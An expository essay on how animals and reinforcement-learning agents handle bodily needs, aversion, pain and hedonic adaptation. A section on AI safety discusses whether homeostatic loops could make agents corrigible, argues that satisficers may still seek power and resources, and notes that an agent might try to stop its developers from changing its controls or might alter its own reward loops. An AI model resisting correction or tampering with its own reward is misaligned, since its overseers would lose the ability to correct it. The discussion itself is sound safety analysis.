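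Later that day the rats tasted the strong salt solution and liked it, but this did not make the lever more attractive. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the solution since.

In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active cells. Fos rose most when the salt lever was presented during a salt shortage, including in the ventral tegmental area, where the dopamine cells are. A later study, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), recorded from those cells directly. When rats with normal salt levels tasted salt, the cells' activity fell below its usual rate. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. The study also notes that salt may be the only food that changes from punishment to reward in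 this way. These results may therefore not apply to other needs.

### Why stored values are not enough

A temporal-difference learner could not have done what the rats did. Suppose the salt water is worth −1 and training has brought the value of the lever down to −1 as well. On the day of the test, the learner backs away from the lever because of that value. No salt follows, so the prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1, and the lever's value starts to rise towards zero. It cannot rise above zero until the learner has tasted the salt and received a positive reward.

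Such a learner is *model-free*, meaning that it stores how good past outcomes were but not what they were. A *model-based* learner also stores what leads to what, so it can predict that salt water will follow the lever. That prediction alone would not have helped the rats either, because a planner usually looks up how good an outcome was in the past, and the rats' only memories of strong salt were unpleasant, as Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have predicted the taste itself and then worked out its value anew for a body short of salt.

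*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed a formula for this. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the brain adds the logarithm of a factor κ, which represents the current bodily state, to the learned value of the outcome. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value stays the same. If the learned value is −2 and salt shortage raises κ to 20, the result is −2 + 3, or about 1. Adding matters because multiplying −2 by any positive number would leave it negative. But the formula describes the change without explaining it. The sugar lever stayed as attractive as before, so κ must have risen for salt alone, and the brain would have to identify the salt lever before it could apply the right κ.

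### When need fails to change behaviour

In other experiments, rats seem not to know what their bodies need. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Steven Byrnes compares the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty, in sessions without a lever or chain, preferred the lever.

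Byrnes thinks that need can affect behaviour in two ways. First, an animal can learn from experience that sugar water is good when it feels thirsty, with the feeling of thirst as one more input to its learning. This works for distant goals, but only after the animal has had the experience. Second, inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine simple forecasts from the rest of the brain, such as "salt is about to touch the tongue", with the state of the body. These circuits need no experience of the new state, but Byrnes suspects that the forecasts reach only a few seconds ahead. In the salt experiment the squirt came the instant the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap.

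The best evidence for this explanation is how rats used the flap in front of the food. Balleine found that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but then did not push the flap to reach the food. The change in hunger immediately affected the step closest to eating but not the earlier one. Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon in the afternoon and was sick that night from too much wine. The next morning he set off thirsty to buy another watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he came close to the stalls.

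Byrnes also raises a simpler possibility. Laboratory rats may occasionally run slightly short of salt and eat something slightly salty, and they could have learned a general rule from that. The salt experiment cannot fully rule this out, though the rats would have had to generalize a long way, from faintly salty feed to a liquid three times as salty as seawater.

### The hunger loop

Salt shortage is rare in a laboratory, but every animal gets hungry. The slow part of hunger is a feedback loop, which Byrnes sets out in a comment on Beren Millidge's essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*:

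1. An animal with little fat has little leptin in its blood, because leptin is a hormone that fat cells release.
2. Leptin restrains a group of neurons in the hypothalamus. When there is less of it, these neurons become more active.
3. The neurons send signals around the brain that make the animal feel hungry, look for food and save energy.
4. The animal eats more and burns less, and over time it puts on fat.
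5. The new fat releases more leptin, the neurons quieten down and appetite falls.

The hypothalamus also responds to faster signals from glucose in the blood and food in the mouth and stomach, so a meal reduces hunger long before it adds any fat. Its neurons connect to the dopamine cells, among others, and presumably change how strongly those cells respond to food. Nobody knows how a change in the reward signal so quickly alters behaviour that took a long time to learn, and Millidge regards this as one of the great unsolved problems of the field.

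Millidge describes the loop as correcting an error, the gap between actual and expected leptin levels. Byrnes objects that no part of the circuit holds a target or subtracts anything from it. A loop can settle at a steady level without a stored target. For example, an animal might eat 12 minus its fat level each day and burn 2. At a level of 10 it eats 2 and stays the same. At 8 it eats 4 and gains. The animal behaves as if its target were 10, but that number isn't stored anywhere, and if the animal began to burn 3 a day it would settle at 9. Millidge replies that the two descriptions are equivalent. They often are for predicting appetite, but an engineer who copies the loop has to decide whether the agent should keep a fixed target or let its steady level shift when conditions change.

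### Reward as progress towards a target

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, put the target in explicitly. They treat the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature, each with an ideal level. *Drive* is the distance of the whole body from those ideals, and reward is the amount by which an event reduces drive:

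reward = drive before − drive after

This is homeostatic reward. With a single quantity, a target of 10 and drive equal to the squared distance from the target, two units of food earn the following:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Level after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

Only the state of the body differs between rows; the food and the reward function stay the same. The rule also makes the agent cautious. At level 4, a certain two units of food give a reward of 20, while an even chance of four units or nothing gives an average of 16 (half of 32), so the agent prefers the certain meal.

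Keramati and Gutkin's full formula has two adjustable exponents:

drive = (|gap₁|ⁿ + |gap₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

When n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, one need can weaken the reward from meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need again gives the squared distance, so a meal that narrows a hunger gap from 6 to 4 gives a reward of 20. If the animal also has a thirst gap of 6, the same meal gives a reward of only about 11.5. Real animals show this kind of competition, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

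The paper's main result is a proof that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the targets as it can over time, as long as it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that went from level 4 to level 10 would collect a total reward of 36 whether it ate at once or nearly starved first. Discounting makes early relief worth more, so the agent returns to its targets as soon as it can.

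The penalty for moving away from the target is just as important. An agent that lets itself fall from level 10 to 4 loses 36. It regains 36 when it later eats its way back, but discounting makes that reward worth less, so the agent gains nothing by going hungry on purpose. If a designer rewarded eating when hungry but left out the penalty for becoming hungry, the agent could gain reward by repeatedly starving itself and then eating.

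A learner with this reward can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an older experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, every day. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the researchers then gave the cue without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. A simple thermostat could not do this because it reacts only after the temperature has changed.

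Food takes time to digest, but dopamine cells respond to it immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will help the body. Thirsty animals will learn to peck a key that delivers water to the mouth but not one that delivers it straight to the stomach, even though both quench thirst equally well. The estimate can be wrong, as with saccharin, which tastes as if it contains energy but has none, so an animal will work for it and get no benefit.

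This theory can reproduce the salt result if the agent predicts what it is about to receive and calculates the reward from that prediction. Suppose the lever signals four units of salt and the body's target level is 10. The predicted salt is worth −16 when the body is at level 10 and 32 when it is at level 4. An agent that had stored only the −16 would still run away from the lever at level 4. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same kind of drive calculation to dopamine recordings, and its model reproduces how taste and salt shortage jointly determine the dopamine response.

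### Artificial agents with needs

An artificial agent that keeps a separate value for each need can change its preferences at once, without planning ahead. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain does this. Suppose an agent in a maze has learned that the left arm is worth 3 in food and 0 in water, and that the right arm is worth 1 in food and 2 in water. When it is hungry, it gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2, so the left arm scores 3 and the right arm 1.4. When it is thirsty, it swaps the weights. The left arm then scores 0.6 and the right arm 2.2, so the agent turns right without any new learning. In the same way, the salt lever's value in salt would stay constant, and the weight on salt would change from negative to positive.

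The model implies that different dopamine cells should respond more to errors about different kinds of reward, which would be another reason for the variety found among these cells. Millidge argues that some such mechanism must be simple and very old, because insects also adjust to their needs and have no cortex to plan with. In both this model and Byrnes's account of inherited circuits, the brain makes several separate forecasts, and the state of the body determines how much each one counts.

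After reweighting, the separate values add up correctly only for the behaviour the agent was following when it learned them. Suppose an agent was always hungry in training and always turned off a corridor to eat before reaching the water at the far end. Its water value for that corridor will be close to zero, so it will not go down the corridor if it suddenly becomes thirsty.

Other researchers make the need part of the reward. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) trains a neural network on homeostatic reward to study eating over long periods. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) treat a drone's falling battery like hunger. Four simulated agents search a building for a radio beacon. Each calculates an urgency signal by adding 0.4 times the share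 of its battery used to 0.4 times the share of mission time passed. The agent subtracts 0.6 times this signal from its reward at every step and acts less randomly as the signal rises.

In every version of the learning system that Shan and colleagues tried, agents with the signal learned to finish the search in fewer steps than agents without it. By the end of training both kinds took direct routes, so the signal mainly sped up learning. This benefit may have little to do with anything like hunger, because the agents cannot recharge to satisfy the need, and the values they learn depend on their position, not their battery level. The signal works mostly as a penalty for taking too long, together with a gradual reduction in random moves, and the experiment did not test those two effects separately. With homeostatic reward, by contrast, an agent earns reward for reducing a need and stops earning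 it once the need is met.

### Could such loops keep an agent's goals in check?

Millidge thinks loops like hunger could help make powerful AI systems safe. Most bodily needs have a limit, so an animal wants enough food rather than as much as possible. An artificial agent with limited goals should have less reason to pile up money, computing power or influence, which are useful for almost any goal that has no limit.

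Millidge puts more weight on how easily the loops change an animal's goals. A few simple circuits in the hypothalamus redirect a much larger and more capable brain many times a day, almost always without resistance. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets its overseers correct it or change its goals. Millidge takes hunger as proof that a capable learner can be corrigible in this way, and suggests building similar controls into agents. Developers could use them to repair a badly chosen reward or to make an agent cautious when it is unsure what its reward function should be.

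The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes that limited goals remove the motive to seek power. In theory, an agent that accepts any result above some threshold, known as a satisficer, can still tend to seek power. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to ten. Whatever counts as good enough, the second door will usually lead to more good-enough outcomes, so an agent that picks among them at random will usually go through it. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown keep options open in the same way. Turner adds that this argument probably doesn't apply to the real behaviour that people call satisficing. It therefore counts more against a general guarantee that limited goals prevent power-seeking than against Millidge's proposal.

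Homeostatic agents have a more ordinary reason to gather resources, which is to secure their future supply. Even if an agent wants only a limited amount of energy at any moment, that does not limit how much it will do to keep energy available. An agent that must keep its battery near a target for years has to prepare for power cuts, and another generator would always make it a little safer. Keramati and Gutkin's agents learn to prevent a need before it arises, and a sufficiently capable agent could take the same foresight much further.

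Byrnes questions whether hunger changes an animal's goals at all. Suppose one player faces three slot machines whose odds change from time to time without warning. Another faces three machines with fixed odds that pay out food, company or rest, but this player's needs change without the player being able to feel it. Both have the same problem, and both do better with an extra signal, such as a light that shows the current odds for the first player or a feeling of hunger for the second. On this view, a changing need is just another input, and the animal has had one fixed goal all along, roughly "food when hungry, water when thirsty". Its response to hunger would then be little evidence of whether an agent would let someone replace its goal.

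This is the more serious objection, and Millidge partly concedes it in a footnote to the essay, noting that such an animal can be described as having a fixed goal if its bodily state is counted as part of the situation. How much the objection matters depends on what the agent can foresee. A person who is full still packs lunch, because they expect to be hungry later. An agent that could foresee changes to its controls in the same way might prepare for them, or try to stop its developers from making them. An agent that simply reweights stored values, as in *Reward Bases*, acts as if its present weights will last for ever, so it has no reason to protect them, but it also won't prepare for later needs.

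People sometimes interfere with their own loops. Millidge mentions people with bulimia, who eat and then vomit, and suspects that many people would remove the loops altogether if they could, so that pleasure never wore off. Such interference is rare at present, perhaps partly because people have so few ways to alter the loops. A software agent with access to its own code might have more ways to do so.

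## Aversion: punishment, threat and pain

A reinforcement-learning program needs no separate mechanism for punishment. It treats a shock as a negative reward, adds it to any other rewards, and lowers its estimate of the action's value. Robots usually learn this way. Animals have several systems for *aversion*, the signals and behaviour by which an agent avoids or escapes harm. In principle, they could also treat punishment as negative reward, because their dopamine cells already fire less than usual when an expected reward fails to come.

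Part of the explanation may be that nerve cells cannot easily represent negative values. A cell cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, and dopamine cells fire slowly at rest, so they can signal better-than-expected outcomes over a much wider range than worse-than-expected ones. That might justify one extra channel for bad outcomes, but it doesn't explain why different systems deal with a shock, an approaching predator and a healing wound.

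### From a shock to a dip in dopamine

One well-studied aversion pathway starts in the lateral habenula. Cells there mostly respond to rewards and missed rewards in the opposite way to dopamine cells. *Reward and aversion encoding in the lateral habenula* (Mondoloni, Mameli and Congiu, 2022) reports that shocks, heat and puffs of air excite them. When a mouse is shocked on the feet, much of this excitation comes from the hypothalamus.

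Habenula cells excite the cells they connect to, so they need an inhibitory relay to quiet dopamine cells. The rostromedial tegmental nucleus (RMTg), a cluster of cells just behind the ventral tegmental area, is that relay. Several research groups identified it between 2005 and 2009. Jhou's *The rostromedial tegmental (RMTg) "brake" on dopamine and behavior* describes it as an unusually dense inhibitory input to the dopamine cells. A shock excites the habenula, which excites the RMTg, which suppresses dopamine.

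Damage to the habenula stops dopamine cells from responding to a missed reward. Animals also leave a place where researchers stimulate the habenula. When researchers weakened its input from the hypothalamus, mice escaped less from shocks but still moved around normally, which suggests they were less motivated to escape. However, habenula cells vary in their response to harm. A foot shock excites only about a third of them and makes a few fire less.

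The RMTg responds to unpleasant sights, sounds, touches and chemicals, and also to the removal of a lasting reward, as Li, Pullmann and colleagues (2019), in *Generality and opponency of rostromedial tegmental (RMTg) roles in valence processing*, found in rats. But it does not simply add up bad news from the habenula. Li, Vento and colleagues (2019), in *Three rostromedial tegmental afferents drive triply dissociable aspects of punishment learning*, found that it gets different information from three places:

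- The cortex signals cues that warn of punishment, and this input helps the animal hold back.
- The brainstem signals the punishment itself, which makes the animal less likely to repeat the action.
- The habenula signals prediction errors, which change how much punishment the animal expects.

These correspond roughly to the value, reward and error in the temporal-difference formula. A programmer can compute all three from one stream of numbers, but the rat's brain gets them from separate places.

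It is less clear how suppressing dopamine teaches an animal to stop doing something. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded from rats whose actions brought rewards or shocks. Inhibitory input to the ventral tegmental area rose most strongly at shocks when punishment was new. But dopamine cells also became briefly more active after both shocks and rewards, though more so after rewards, so this does not look like a simple dip in dopamine activity. Still, blocking the inhibition during the first punishments made rats lastingly insensitive to punishment, while blocking it later did not.

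The effects of sedatives such as benzodiazepines show that holding back from a punished action and acting to avoid harm are different abilities. According to the review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, animals given these drugs keep doing things that bring punishment, yet they learn faster than usual to perform an action that prevents a shock. If the drugs only made shocks less unpleasant, they should impair both kinds of learning.

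### Dopamine that responds to threats

Some dopamine cells, which send fibres to the rearmost part of the striatum (its tail), become more active when an animal faces danger. Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, found that dopamine in the tail increased with the novelty and intensity of an event but did not reflect the value of rewards. Mice without these cells still shied away from new or intense things at first, but later avoided them less than other mice did.

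Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied these cells in an experiment that involved no pain, described in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*. A thirsty mouse left its shelter to get water from the far end of an arena, where there was a "monster". When the mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to its shelter.

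On the first encounter, every mouse crossed the line, but most fled without drinking. Later that day, they increasingly turned back before the monster had moved. Over several days they got the water more often but still hurried home afterwards, which suggests that they had learned to drink despite the threat rather than forgotten it.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but did not respond to water. In a neighbouring part of the striatum, dopamine responded to water but not to the monster. A big monster produced a larger response in the tail than a small one, and the mice avoided it more. Mice with larger responses also avoided the monster more often (correlation of 0.69).

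The D1 neurons in the tail of the striatum promoted avoidance, while the D2 neurons helped mice overcome the threat. The nucleus accumbens has the same two main cell types, but there the D1 neurons drive the calculation of reward errors. A system like the tail lets an animal learn about danger before it is harmed. A mouse that could learn only from injuries would have to survive an attack before it began to avoid predators.

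The ordinary reward system also helps with escape. In a similar task, *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum* (Green, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) found that dopamine in the lower striatum tracked how fast a mouse was approaching its current goal, whether water or shelter, as one would expect from a temporal-difference error. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked how close the threat was and where it was relative to the mouse. Mice that lost either group of dopamine cells became worse at avoiding the threat.

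Threat responses also have to fade if an animal is to look for food. In *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, mice learned that an odour predicted either water or a puff of air. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to the puff at first and less with repetition. When the researchers used light to prevent this decline, the mice adapted less to the puffs and were slower to learn about the water.

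### Does serotonin signal punishment?

Serotonin, another chemical messenger, often counteracts dopamine. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a proposal by Daw and colleagues that bursts of serotonin signal a punishment prediction error, making serotonin the opposite of dopamine. Dayan and Huys (2008), in *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood*, suggested instead that serotonin helps people stop pursuing thoughts that lead somewhere bad, so that when serotonin falls, they follow more of these thoughts and meet more unpleasant surprises.

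Evidence from people only partly supports the idea that serotonin is dopamine's opposite. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 studies that gave healthy volunteers either a placebo or a drug affecting one of the two chemicals. Raising serotonin increased learning from punishment, or sensitivity to it, by 0.32 standard deviations and had no clear effect on learning from reward. Raising dopamine increased learning from reward by 0.26 standard deviations and had no clear effect on learning from punishment.

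Serotonin probably affects how people learn from punishment, but it is not simply a negative version of dopamine. When Mkrtchian and colleagues pooled every kind of response to punishment, the effect of serotonin was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.49, which includes zero. The effect became clearer only after they removed outlying studies. Serotonin also made people more willing to wait for a larger reward, which has no obvious connection with punishment, and in some animal experiments serotonin cells fire in response to cues for reward.

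### Pain as an alarm and a controller

A brief pain, such as the sting of a hot pan, interrupts what a person is doing and teaches them not to do it again. In models of learning, unexpected pain works much like unexpected reward, producing an error that changes later predictions. The ache of an injury lasts much longer, and its function is to keep the person resting, guarding the damaged part and avoiding heavy work while the body heals.

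The difficulty is that the brain has only unreliable evidence about whether an injury has healed. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2026), in *Homeostasis after injury*, model this as a decision under uncertainty. In their simulation, an agent that may be injured can be active, rest, or probe the injury, for example by putting weight on a leg that was recently broken. The payoffs are:

| Action | If injured | If healed |
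|---|---|---|
| Be active | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe the injury | −4 | 0 |

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is still injured. Being active is then worth −150 on average, and resting is worth 0. If it knew whether it was injured, it could always choose the action worth +100. A probe reduces reward by only 2 on average, so it is worth making several painful probes to find out. This would explain why people keep pressing a bruise or bending a sore back.

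The model treats lasting pain as the strength of the agent's belief that it is injured. This is an assumption rather than a result of the simulation, but it suggests one way that pain could outlast an injury. When Mahajan and colleagues raised the penalty for probing an injury from 4 to 16, an agent that had already healed preferred to wait. Waiting avoided the pain of probing but provided much less information, so the agent believed it was hurt for longer and more often rested when it could have been active.

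Hunger and thirst can also suppress lasting pain, presumably because an injured animal that never looks for food will starve. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein and colleagues that traced this effect to a group of brainstem cells where signals about different needs converge. A fixed penalty for moving while injured would not capture this tradeoff, because the best amount of rest depends on how badly the animal needs food.

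### Freezing and other built-in responses

A *Pavlovian response* is a built-in reaction to a predicted event, such as approaching food or freezing at signs of a predator. The animal does not first work out whether the reaction will help. An *instrumental action* is one the animal has learned from its consequences, such as pressing a lever for food.

Freezing is often useful. When a dark shape looms overhead, a mouse freezes or runs for shelter, and a short pause can give it time to identify the danger. Trying several responses and learning from the results would be much riskier.

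The same reaction causes trouble when safety requires a different action. A person who has to reach towards a frightening object to prevent a shock may pull back instead. Fear can also outlast the danger. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, people gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to associate with shocks. They did so less over time, but many still avoided it strongly after 324 trials without a shock. Avoidance can sustain itself because each escape brings relief, and someone who always stays away never learns that the threat has gone.

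Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, simulated how much influence such fear should have. Their agent combined an ordinary learner with a separate fear learner, which recorded only punishment and pushed the agent to withdraw. A weight, ω (omega), determined how much the fear learner affected each choice:

preference for an action = (1 − ω) × its learned value + ω × the push from fear

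The agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1, and some squares gave it 0.1 in pain. With ω fixed at 0.5, it received less pain than without fear but took more steps to learn the task. At 0.9 it did badly on both measures, because it avoided painful squares so strongly that it wandered without finding the goal.

A changing weight worked better. The researchers made ω depend on the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, so that fear had more influence when outcomes were uncertain and less as the agent learned. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and learned in far fewer steps. ω fell only to 0.42, because one move in ten went in the wrong direction at random, so some uncertainty always remained.

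The researchers then looked for the same pattern in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers chose whether to touch or withdraw from coloured jellyfish, and a wrong choice could bring a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the choice made no difference in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the correct choice avoided pain 80% of the time.

A model that gave fear less influence when uncertainty was lower fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one that kept fear's influence constant. However, direct comparisons of their behaviour showed no statistically significant effect. Uncertainty only ever decreased during the experiment, so the results cannot rule out that fear's influence faded with practice. A better test would make some outcomes less predictable halfway through.

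Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some anxiety comes from failing to reduce fear once the world becomes predictable. They admit that a single learner more sensitive to punishment might behave much like their two learners.

### One learner or two

Suppose an agent has two routes to food. Route A gives a reward of 10 but has a 5% risk of losing 100, and route B always gives a reward of 4. On average, A is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so an agent that maximises expected reward picks A. The designer can make the agent more cautious by doubling one number in the reward function, the weight on harm. A is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0, and the agent picks B.

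A separate pain learner is useful only if it does something that this change cannot. It might, for example, remember harm for longer. Suppose a single learner correctly estimates route A at 5 and corrects its estimate by a tenth of each error. A trip with an accident brings 10 − 100 = −90, which lowers the estimate to −4.5. After nine more accident-free trips along A, the estimate is back above 4 and the learner prefers A again.

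The agent can instead use one learner to track the food and another to track the pain. The pain estimate starts at −5. It changes by a tenth of the error when the pain is worse than expected, but by only a hundredth when the pain is milder. The same bad trip moves the estimate to −14.5, which again makes A worth −4.5 in total. This time, A looks better than B only after 88 trips without an accident, but the agent can still learn quickly if the food improves. Mahajan and Seymour say that later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite a separate fear memory of this kind.

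The slow forgetting also makes the pain learner overestimate the loss. Over many trips, it would come to predict a loss of about 34 per trip, although the true average is 5. It would therefore keep the agent away from A long after the accident, which is useful if another accident might be fatal but wasteful if the agent can recover from the loss.

Another possible advantage of learning about pain separately is that it allows a different rule for predicting the future. Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour's *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017) introduced MaxPain, an algorithm that learns separate values for reward and pain, then combines them to choose an action. It calculates reward values as if the agent will take the best available action next, as in the standard method called Q-learning, and pain values as if the agent will take the worst one.

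The difference matters on a path beside a cliff where stepping off carries a penalty of 100. Q-learning doesn't penalize moving to the edge, because the best next move is to keep walking. MaxPain's pain learner calculates values as if the agent will step off. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives the move to the edge a value of −90 and the move before that −81, so the agent starts to keep its distance. This is sensible early in training, when the agent makes many random moves and might well step off by accident.

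The two learners can also have different time horizons. If the pain learner has a discount factor of 0.5, the values become −50 and −25, and a few steps further away the cliff has little effect. The agent stays cautious near the edge, while food can still attract it from far away. Without a limit like this, the worst-case rule can make the agent fear places far from the danger. Mahajan and Seymour describe a similar rule that other researchers use to model anxiety.

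MaxPain's rule would not change the choice between routes A and B, because no further moves follow and the average pain on A is still 5. A different worst-case rule covers bad luck as well as bad moves. An agent using it compares the worst result on A, −90, with the certain 4 on B and picks B, even if the chance of an accident is one in a million. A less extreme rule, *conditional value at risk*, averages only the worst share of outcomes. If that share is the worst tenth, half of those trips along A bring an accident, and A scores −40. An agent needs to learn the spread of outcomes to use this rule, but it does not need a separate pain learner.

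MaxPain improved early learning and safety in a grid world and in a version of a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Later work extended it to neural networks that use camera images and laser scans to steer a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Learning early to avoid pain helped the robot reach its goals later.

*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) describes the latest version, in which the reward and pain learners influence each other during training as well as when the robot chooses a move. Wang and Uchibe tested it on a simulated TurtleBot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. A standard single learner took the longest routes and had the most collisions. An earlier version with separate learners reduced collisions quickly, but its collision rate varied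 considerably in the hardest maze. The new version was slightly slower at first but had a steadier collision rate and took routes of competitive length.

This comparison does not show that separating reward from pain made the robot safer. Another single learner, which averaged over possible next moves instead of assuming the best one, also had far fewer collisions than the standard learner. Wang and Uchibe also tuned two important settings of the new method for these experiments but took the older methods' settings from previous work.

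Giving the pain learner its own store of past experiences had a clearer benefit. An agent that learns to avoid pain soon has few new painful experiences to learn from. In Wang and Uchibe's three-room grid, the agent with separate stores learned faster and had fewer collisions. When the reward and pain learners strongly influenced each other, agents with a single shared store often went back to risky shortcuts.

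A single reward signal can also produce safe behaviour if the penalty for unsafe states is large enough. In *ROSARL* (2023), an agent estimates this penalty from the rewards and values it has seen so far, then uses it as an ordinary negative reward. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The designer doesn't need to guess the size of the penalty, and the agent doesn't need a second learner.

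Other designers keep harm separate by setting a limit on it. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a driving program a "fear" signal that predicts danger. The program learns to drive well while keeping the average fear signal below a set level. If the limit on routes A and B were an average loss of 1 per trip, the agent could take A on one trip in five and B on the rest. In the driving program, fear still becomes a weighted penalty on a single score.

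Most of these methods deal with danger outside the agent. Wang and Uchibe's robot loses points when it hits a wall, but the collision does not damage it, so it never has to decide whether to rest, test a wheel or carry on. Mahajan and Seymour found very few models that cover both avoiding harm and coping with an injury.

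## Hedonic adaptation: why good things stop feeling good

*Hedonic adaptation* is the return of feeling towards its usual level after circumstances improve or worsen, even while the new circumstances last. Someone delighted by a pay rise in January may think of it as ordinary salary by the summer. Adaptation differs from the easing of pain as an injury heals, where the cause is going away, and from satiety, which wears off by the next meal.

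Some researchers argue that hedonic adaptation helps both animals and artificial agents choose and learn, even though a reward that shrinks with success would seem to weaken the reason to succeed.

### How far people adapt

In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents with people who had experienced neither. The winners were hardly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy, but by less than many people would guess. But the researchers questioned each person only once, so they could not tell whether the winners had become happier and then adapted, or had never become much happier.

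Panel studies can separate these possibilities because they survey the same people year after year. *Hedonic Capital*, an economics paper, describes the general pattern as a form of mean reversion, in which people recover from bad events and get used to good ones. But after losing a job or becoming disabled, people on average remain less satisfied with their lives than before, often for years.

Survey ratings are also hard to compare over time because people may change how they use the scale. Someone who rates their life at 7 out of 10 both before and after a pay rise may feel no better, or may feel better but have raised their idea of what a 10 would be. Experiments lasting only minutes reduce this problem, but they cannot show what happens over years.

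### An equation for momentary happiness

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), volunteers chose between safe and risky sums of money and reported every few trials how happy they were at that moment. Their recent expectations and prediction errors explained their answers, but their earnings did not. The result held in a replication with 18,420 people.

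The equation is:

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ λ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ λ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ λ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

w₀ is the person's baseline mood, and the other weights set how strongly each kind of event affects their current mood. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose the safe option on trial j. EV is the expected value of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the prediction error, which is the result of the gamble minus its expected value. Each Σ adds up all trials so far, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less.

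Suppose w₂ is 0.4, w₃ is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, and a person takes a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing. The expected value is £1, so a win is £1 better than expected and raises happiness by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. A loss is £1 worse than expected and changes happiness by 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The effect halves with each further trial, so three trials later the win adds only 0.125.

If the stakes then double permanently, individual wins and losses affect happiness more, but the prediction errors average zero over many gambles. The expected values double, so they add 0.4 × 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.6 to average happiness, up from 0.8. The equation therefore implies that people adapt only partly to better prospects, as they do in the panel studies, although those studies cover years rather than minutes.

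*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fits the equation, with an added term for slow drift in mood, to four datasets. On average, the equation explained 64% to 69% of the variation in a person's ratings in three datasets and 47% in the fourth, which came from a clinical study. Prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values in all four.

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated the chance of winning from the size of the win. In their task, the amount won on one trial did not help people learn which option was more likely to win. The amount affected people's choices, but their happiness depended on how surprising it was to win or lose, not on how surprising the amount was. Momentary happiness therefore seems closer to a teaching signal than to a running total of winnings.

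### Dopamine cells adjust to the range on offer

Prediction errors explain why dopamine cells respond less to an expected reward, but the cells also adjust to how much rewards vary. *Uncertainty–guided learning with scaled prediction errors in the basal ganglia* describes an experiment in which Tobler and colleagues showed monkeys one of three pictures. Each picture was followed by juice half the time and by nothing otherwise, and the amount of juice depended on the picture. The largest amount was ten times the smallest, yet *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the cells responded equally to all three when the juice arrived.

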